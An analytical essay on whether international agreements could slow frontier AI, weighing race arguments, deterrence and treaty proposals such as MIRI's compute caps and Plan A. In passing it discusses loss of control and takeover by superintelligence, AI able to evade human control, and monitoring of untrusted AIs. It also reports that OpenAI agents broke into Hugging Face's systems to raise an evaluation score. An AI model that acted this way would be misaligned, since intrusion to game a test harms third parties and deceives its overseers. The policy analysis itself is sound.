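# Whether international negotiation can slow frontier AI development, and how assumptions about it shape race arguments

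## What a race argument claims, and where negotiation enters it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and during 2026 some of their leaders began to call for a slower pace. Few of these leaders want to stop, and their usual reason is a race argument, which holds that a country or company must develop AI quickly because a rival will otherwise get there first. Most race arguments assume that diplomacy cannot get the rival to slow down too. A rival's negotiability is how far agreements, offers or persuasion can change its conduct. People who agree on nearly everything else about AI can support opposite policies because they disagree about a rival's negotiability.

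For years, the phrase "AI race" could mean ordinary economic competition. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, dates the rise of a stronger version, a race to control the world's future, to 2024. The two essays that did most to spread it were *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

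### Basic terms

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Alignment is the work of making those systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, and current methods are imperfect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) says that most versions describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

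Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats it as a spectrum. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. The idea matters to race arguments because whoever has the AI that is better at AI research would improve faster, so a small lead could become a very large one.

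### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI will give its first owner a decisive advantage.
2. A rival is close behind.
3. The rival will not stop.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than our own.

Therefore we should not slow down.

Advocates seldom state the argument this bluntly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes in the race, comes fairly close. It argues that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, that Chinese developers are "not far behind", and that a Chinese lead would be among the greatest threats to a good outcome. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This objection qualifies the argument, because if there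 is no finish line, a lead is useful but need not be decisive, and losing a few months to caution matters less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Mateusz separates the first premise into two claims, that AI could in principle confer such a lead and that the United States could obtain it soon enough to justify the effort. The United States did not succeed in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being much stronger than its opponents, and China is far stronger than either opponent was. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly questions how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination.

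The fourth premise's comparison of victories also tacitly assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Mateusz quotes the objection that a contest to build uncontrollable AI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. On that view, it matters much less whose laboratory finishes first.

Negotiation enters a race argument through the claim that the rival will not stop. This could mean that China is racing now, that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone, or that China would refuse or break an agreement under which both countries slowed and each could check on the other. A race argument needs the third claim, which the first two do not establish, because a country's racing against a racing rival shows little about what it would do under a deal. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but still rejects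 much of the case for racing. Yet Mateusz finds that advocates commonly go straight from "China would race anyway" to the conclusion that diplomacy is not worth trying.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to back its offer with a threat. This treats China's answer as dependent on the offer and the pressure behind it. If so, the claim that China "will not stop" is incomplete unless it specifies both.

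If China would keep a suitable agreement, the conclusion no longer follows, and the remaining premises support a deal. If the first superintelligence would bring domination and the two sides are only months apart, neither can be confident of winning and each has a great deal to lose. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) makes the choice between pausing and racing depend on how negotiation turns out. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have it resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as it could manage without losing.

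Even if negotiation cannot persuade a rival to slow down, the conclusion "we should not slow down" is too strong. A country that is ahead can give up part of its lead to proceed more cautiously, and the larger its lead, the more it can give up.

### The players and the gap between them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest American models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. The State of AI Report names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI among the Chinese groups closest to the frontier. A deal would bind governments and leave each to make its own firms comply, so the difference in numbers may matter less to a negotiator than it seems. But a government with dozens of capable developers has more to supervise.

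Chip production is far more concentrated than AI development. American companies such as Nvidia design the most capable chips, and making them depends on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The US government restricts exports to China of the best chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic has reason to stress these figures because it wants tighter export controls, but other evidence also suggests that China is behind in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

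The gap between the models themselves is much narrower. By Epoch AI's index of general capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Estimates from 2026 fall on both sides of that average:

- In the spring CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.
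- Britain's AI Security Institute, as NDTV reported, put leading Chinese open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained system for anyone to run) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.
- In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months and pointed to export controls among the causes.

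The apparent size of the US lead over China depends heavily on how it is measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then found the same model significantly below the newest frontier systems at hacking tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In Chinese state media, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent. That figure does not convert into months, and a small difference in score can take a long time to close. Comparisons of released models also leave out anything each side has built but not released.

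Seven months is still a reasonable working figure for the lead, but it is less time than people want for reducing the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Getting that much time requires either a rival that also slows down or a longer lead, which helps explain why Anthropic emphasizes chip controls that it believes could secure an advantage of 12 to 24 months.

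The subtraction is a little too simple, though. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. Part of China's capability comes from American work, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Chinese development would therefore slow too. How much it would slow is uncertain, but that matters more to a decision about slowing down than the present gap does.

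### What "slowing" can mean

Proposals to slow AI differ in whom they bind and what ends the restraint. People who argue about whether China would "agree to slow down" often have different proposals in mind.

Neither unilateral restraint nor an agreement among American companies requires any action from the Chinese government. Unilateral restraint binds only the party that adopts it. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Lifland's modelling gives a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research if Anthropic keeps to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress. An agreement among companies would cover more developers. In July 2026, senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for government help in building the tools to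 slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

A bilateral deal would bind the United States and China, while a global treaty would also be meant to bind everyone else who might build frontier AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an intermediate case in which China and the members of NATO sign but some weaker states do not.

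A pause with an end date is the simplest to check because everyone knows when it ends. But Finke observes that developers who expect no renewal can spend the pause preparing to speed up once it ends. A halt could instead have no set date and last until safety is shown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China, which would stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk and would leave today's safe applications available. The difficulty is agreeing on who decides that the risk has passed. A ceiling that rises by agreement is milder than either a pause or a halt. Finke's version caps the compute that anyone may use to train a model and raises the cap in steps as the parties' conditions are met. Progress would continue under the cap because better data and algorithms improve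 models even when compute stays fixed.

Pacing, in Amodei's sense, is milder still. Companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

These differences affect which agreements each country might accept. A compute ceiling would probably constrain the leader first, because the follower has fewer chips, so it could appeal more to China than to the United States. An indefinite halt would preserve whatever ranking existed when it was signed. Evidence that China would reject the halt would therefore not show that it would reject the ceiling.

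### Two ways of describing the standoff

Game theory has two simple models of rivals who would both gain from restraint but may not achieve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing wins the lead if the other side holds back and avoids defeat if the other side races. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to AI companies after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

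In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, and races only because it fears the other is racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can then both sustain themselves, and two rivals may be stuck racing, the worse outcome, only because they doubt each other.

Much commentary does not distinguish the two. According to a post on the blog Continuations, no AI company can slow down alone without losing ground, yet all would be better off if they slowed together. That could be true in either game. The games differ in how a government would act if it knew its rival had stopped. If it would try to pull ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement has to remove the incentive to cheat, through penalties or through detection early enough for the other side to respond. If it would gladly stop too, an agreement may need to provide little more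 than reliable information about the rival.

Whether a government is tempted to cheat on an agreement depends largely on its beliefs about alignment. It will be tempted if it expects the first superintelligence to obey its owner, but if it expects to lose control of the system, it has nothing to gain from building it first. Washington and Beijing may not share the same belief, so a negotiator could face one government that wants only reassurance and another that would defect if it thought it could get away with it.

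## The view that rivals will not agree, so the race must be won

The best-known statement of this view is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and could even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He also argues that if a dictatorship won, its people might never be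 able to remove it, because an army and police force of obedient robots would not join a coup.

Aschenbrenner thinks the technology is unsafe. He expects that the United States may have to slow down at critical moments to check its systems, and he fears a close race because neither side could then slow down without falling behind. But he calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" and concludes that democracies must get well ahead and use that lead to set the rules.

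### Why agreement looks out of reach

Aschenbrenner's main reason is that the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to want a safety treaty would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind for good, so they would be tempted to break it. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Even if one side had started a crash programme to build more, the other could still have retaliated, so cheating offered little advantage. An agreement to hold no warheads would have been much less stable, because whoever secretly rebuilt a few could have threatened everyone else. He sees a halt to frontier AI as similar to such an agreement, and says that "breakout", a secret or open return to development by a party that had agreed to stop, would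 be "too easy".

This argument does not depend on a particular view of the Chinese government, since Washington would feel the same temptation. Other writers rely more on the character of the regime. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, that countries cheat when they feel threatened and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, expect that American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They think Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat".

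These accounts of China are hard to reconcile. McBride and Thierer think China is unlikely to join an agreement, and point to its refusal to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. Dodge and Hochberg think it is keen to join. Either would be a reason for caution about signing, but neither shows how China would behave under a deal that made cheating easy to detect.

Secrecy also makes detection difficult. McBride and Thierer accept that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons, because the components are scarce, expensive or bulky. To monitor AI, they argue, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which no state or company is likely to grant. Companies had already refused requests for early access from the first government AI safety institutes. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, holds that China "cannot accept" checks that would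 give third parties access to its developers' training processes and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that monitoring one would expose the other. The objection is weaker against schemes that would count chips without inspecting models.

Time is also short. In a June 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic favoured a coordinated slowdown but acknowledged that earlier verification regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks the company understated the barriers. He estimates that AI that can evade human control is perhaps two years away, and he adds an obstacle that Anthropic left out: "China is unlikely to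 play ball". In his view, China is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American lead. (The Council on Foreign Relations published the article but takes no institutional position.) The lack of time is most serious for a treaty that needs its full verification system from the first day. A smaller slowdown agreed early could allow time to build the rest.

Neither government seems to want limits on its industry. Chatham House says the United States has "no incentive" to bind its AI companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and that it currently prefers not to regulate them at all. This reluctance and China's objection to inspection make enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present", according to Chatham House.

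### What the White House has said

American policy since 2025 supports Chatham House's view. President Trump revoked the previous administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025, and that July the White House published a plan titled *Winning the Race*. In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). That same month David Sacks, the investor who had shaped much of this policy as Trump's "AI czar", said the US led China by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

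The position hardened in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him. Sacks wrote that the appeal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer ones. He said the companies could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Trump called the companies' concerns a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." On 26 September, just after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he ruled out "putting on brakes" and rejected cooperation with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

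The administration is open to some limits and to talks. In June 2026 it used export-control law to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave worried companies the same advice as Sacks, but he also called dialogue with China crucial and expected productive talks on avoiding shared risks, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026).

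These statements are good evidence that an agreement was unlikely in September 2026, but poor evidence that the rival will not stop. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. An American who calls a deal impossible because Washington does not want one is describing a policy that Washington could change.

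There is distrust on the Chinese side too. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state-media report based on the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed the views of Chinese experts who saw no real difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not, because they believed both aimed to contain China. Their suspicion of the United States is much like Goldstein's suspicion of Beijing, although two state outlets selected the experts, and their views may not reflect what Chinese officials think in private.

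People can doubt that governments will agree without concluding that they should race. Chatham House expects that serious governance may come only after a crisis, once inaction is visibly worse than coordination. Goldstein concludes by favouring a collective effort despite steep odds. An advocate who moves from "no agreement" to "win the race" also has to explain what winning would achieve and how the winner would survive its own technology.

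### Winning first and negotiating afterwards

Amodei offered such an explanation in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and called it an "entente strategy".

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which is the stick.
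3. It offers a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same bargain.

Aschenbrenner's plan also ends with an offer of a deal. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and promises not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

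Both men therefore expect to negotiate eventually. They claim that a rival will accept terms once it knows it has lost, but that while it still hopes to win, it will either refuse them or break them. If so, whether a rival will negotiate depends on the balance of power, and the rival has a strong reason to act before that balance tips. Aschenbrenner sees this, and his offer is partly meant to head off a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western project.

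The plan's main weakness is that the lead may be too short for the leader to make its own system safe and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and that he wants about two years. He says caution might require, for example, a six-month delay in the middle of rapid self-improvement. If the lead matched Epoch AI's average gap of seven months, that delay would cut it to one month.

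Aschenbrenner opposes a treaty because he thinks it would be unstable when a few months' advantage could decide everything. But in that case, the leader could hardly spend a few months on safety without risking its lead. If a lead of months matters less than he fears, slowing down for safety would be less risky, and being cheated by a rival would also do less harm.

Holders of the view have two replies. One is to lengthen the lead. Aschenbrenner would lock down American laboratories, because he thinks China could otherwise steal the key algorithms or the finished models. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, relies on chips. He wrote there that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if every company in the democracies slowed down. But he thought democracies could hold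 the autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, and then "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully. (By September he supported pacing, along with negotiations with China.)

The other reply, from Sacks and Trump, is that the danger is exaggerated. If so, a lead of six to nine months is long enough, because little of it would be needed for safety work. McBride and Thierer also doubt that AI brings new catastrophic threats. This reply is consistent, but it rejects Aschenbrenner and Amodei's premise that the danger is serious, and it will not persuade anyone who takes loss of control seriously.

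The buffer plan is coherent, but it requires a longer lead than Epoch AI's index has shown at any time since 2023. Amodei himself complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made. Someone also has to decide to use the lead to slow down. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and gave this as a reason not to slow down, and a government that reasons this way will not become more cautious as its lead grows.

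Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the "suicide race" objection in a reply to the entente plan soon after Amodei published it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners. He thinks the winner would probably build something nobody controls, even with a few extra months of lead, because AI capability is advancing much faster than the ability to control it. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI smarter than humans could take over. Unlike him, they expect to keep control of it.

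Tegmark's alternative reverses the order of the entente plan by starting with domestic rules. Each country would push ahead with what he calls tool AI, which is controllable and helps people accomplish specific goals. It would forbid its companies to build anything more powerful until they could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines must. Governments would do this out of self-interest, since none wants to lose control at home, so they would not need to trust a rival at the outset. Once these rules were in place, the United States and China would have a common interest in making everyone else follow them.

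If tool AI just means controllable AI, the proposal amounts to building only safe systems, and much depends on whether regulators can tell which systems are safe. China might also race even if the West held back. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is far more likely than loss of control could still see racing as the smaller risk. Tegmark answers that even then it would be irrational to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it, and that both countries could keep developing controllable tools under existing nuclear deterrence. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about the odds of solving alignment in time, and only partly about China.

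### Speed as a source of stability

In her chapter of the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends fast development without arguing that one side must win. She is concerned about the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something transformative may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma in international relations. When one country arms to protect itself, others cannot be sure its purpose is defensive, so they assume the worst and arm too. In the extreme, striking early can seem safer than waiting. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI makes the problem worse because a country can count its rival's missiles but cannot easily see progress hidden in code, data and private computing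 clusters. Getting through this period of uncertainty faster would leave less time for a fatal mistake. AGI might then help leaders avoid later mistakes by simulating how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Her argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments and leading companies can observe some signs of one another's progress, such as published test results and the amount of compute in use. She concedes that this creates another prisoner's dilemma, because a country that discloses its progress while its rival hides may lose out, and China might decide that secrecy is to its advantage. Her argument therefore still requires rivals to cooperate by choosing to be open with each other, though this is a smaller demand than stopping.

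Kreps also places full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Amodei and Goldstein see the present as the last year or two of development. Shortening decades of uncertainty is quite different from hurrying through a final year or two.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the opposite side in the next chapter. He thinks speed itself is the hazard, because competitors cut corners. By 2025 companies typically described outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held finished models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy allowing it to relax its safeguards if others did. Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods may explain some of the shorter schedules. Still, his evidence comes from how AI companies have behaved under competition, while Kreps relies mainly on an analogy with the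 early nuclear era.

### Threats in place of treaties

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect mutual threats to restrain rivals where treaties do not. They argue that a government that saw its rival approaching dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking data centres. Each side can foresee this, so each has reason not to seek dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The scheme needs no treaty or invited inspectors, so it appeals to people who think governments will not agree. It also contradicts the entente plan, because a coalition cannot win the race if its rival can wreck its data centres.

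For the threat to work, a rival must believe that the other side's superintelligence would overpower it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives about 70 percent odds that this premise holds for China, because it expects Chinese leaders to understand much better what AI can do. The main doubt comes from nuclear weapons. A country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. James Fearon argues similarly, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. If he is right, a nuclear-armed country could tolerate a rival's superintelligence, and would have less reason to race or to risk a war to prevent it.

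Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders may act on their fears even if Fearon is right. He adds that a government may not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack or covert sabotage, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Aschenbrenner also predicted that rivals would want to disable each other's computing clusters, but he counted this among the dangers of the race because it rewards whoever strikes first. The same temptation could restrain both sides or start a war, depending on how well each understands what the other will tolerate. A threat deters only if the rival knows what would trigger it, so even governments that had given up on treaties would need to tell each other which actions they would not tolerate.

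## The view that rivals can agree to halt or slow development

The most detailed plans for an agreement assume that each side will suspect the other of cheating. Their proponents accept that neither Washington nor Beijing would sign today. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they think this can change within a few years, as governments come to see what uncontrolled AI could do to them, and they want workable terms to be ready by then.

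Two plans are the most far-reaching. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would halt progress towards superintelligence as soon as possible and keep it halted, for decades if necessary. The other, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), would let progress continue more slowly under joint American and Chinese supervision.

### MIRI's treaty

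*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The treaty's drafters say they are not policymakers and that their figures are best guesses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use the same main figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) and set out the political strategy behind them.

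The main limit is on the computation used to train a model. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations a chip performs.

- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code to a new international agency first. It could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days.
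- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train freely.

A tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, so that companies could not simply keep improving them.

These ceilings are low enough that the treaty would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the paper's estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy interprets draft American and Chinese rules as pointing to a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 100 to 1,000 times MIRI's limit, and crossing it would bring closer regulation rather than a ban. Under the treaty, people could keep using today's models, and the agency's council could exempt uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

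To enforce the training limits, governments need to know where the chips are. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who kept a cluster just under that size could break the training ban only very slowly.

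Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could get the same result as the two-year job in about three days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is practical here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They think governments could keep track of that many people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

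In the draft treaty, the agency answers to a council of 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each has one vote, and a simple majority can approve a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could be outvoted on an inspection of its own data centres. The November paper starts with a council of only those two countries. The United States and China would probably find that easier to accept, although a council of two can deadlock.

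Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If any country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means that the paper does not specify. According to the draft's annotations, a single superintelligence built by a non-member is comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange and members must treat it accordingly, which seems to allow for military force.

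Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign an agreement because they fear for their survival. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should make a government stop, and cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at least that high. Governments that expected to lose control of superintelligence would be in an assurance game, where each prefers to stop if the others do, and inspections would give each one evidence that the others had stopped. They think the influence of the United States and China would then bring in nearly every other country, helped by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure.

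They also say that the political will does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They therefore propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding heavier obligations as support grows, much as arms control has usually developed. The treaty's drafters advise against starting small because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

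Going slowly also makes the treaty harder to enforce. Chips spread, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Once someone has trained an AI that can do much of AI research by itself, governments would have to control how people use it, besides banning the training of new models. The staged route may well be the only one that governments would accept, but a treaty reached that way would have to cover more than the one MIRI drafted.

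### Plan A

Plan A is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. Its six authors include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group. They offer it as a recommendation and put the odds of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it assumes the United States makes only good decisions. In the story, every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, which includes trying to thwart America when it has an incentive to.

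In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the United States proposes a joint regime to China, which accepts. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace nearly all the existing ones. The chips go into licensed data centres, which auditors from both countries can inspect.

Under the proposal, there is no global regulator. Each country supervises its own companies, and firms such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train models and sell access to them. But they have to publish their training methods, under a rule called total research transparency. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo said this would make it easier to spot unsafe practices and to see what values companies were putting into their AIs. It would also help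 other companies and countries catch up, which he considers a benefit because he does not want a few executives or one president to control the most capable systems.

A shared ceiling limits model capability, and both countries raise it at the same rate. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at almost every task, they stop raising it. Vast numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment in guarded data centres. Other AIs and human monitors watch them, so nobody has to assume that they are trustworthy. In the scenario, alignment has become a mature science by 2040, and development towards superintelligence restarts. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

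The proposal also includes a plan for the deal's collapse. Computing power would keep growing under the agreement, so a race that resumed in the 2030s could go much faster than one today. To prevent this, each country would build its new data centres where the other could easily attack them, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the new data centres would be destroyed, ideally by their owners as they withdrew, leaving both countries with roughly the chips they had at the start.

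Plan A gives up far less than a halt would. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The authors expect American output to grow by more than 80 percent a year during the slowdown, with some of the proceeds paid to citizens who have lost their jobs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, puts growth at 30 to 60 percent, which would still be extraordinary.

### Would both sides accept the terms?

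*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China would accept a deal mainly because it is behind and might never catch up once American AI began to improve itself. A deal that held both countries at the same level would give China parity instead of a probable defeat. The paper calls the status quo "terrible" for China and predicts that its leaders will realise this as AI improves. It also predicts that they will share American worries about social disruption and loss of control.

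Tom Davidson's figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* show roughly how much China would gain. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power and China has 8 percent. By 2040, in the scenario, they have 35 and 20 percent, so the American advantage falls from ten to one to less than two to one. China would also have every published American algorithm. Davidson is sympathetic to the plan, but he worries that if the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

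Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the most likely to make Washington reject the deal, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Several reactions that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* make the same point. Mowshowitz accepts that finding terms both countries could sign will be difficult at best, but replies that many agreements looked impossible until the pressure became great enough, and that with AI this capable, both would have a great deal to gain.

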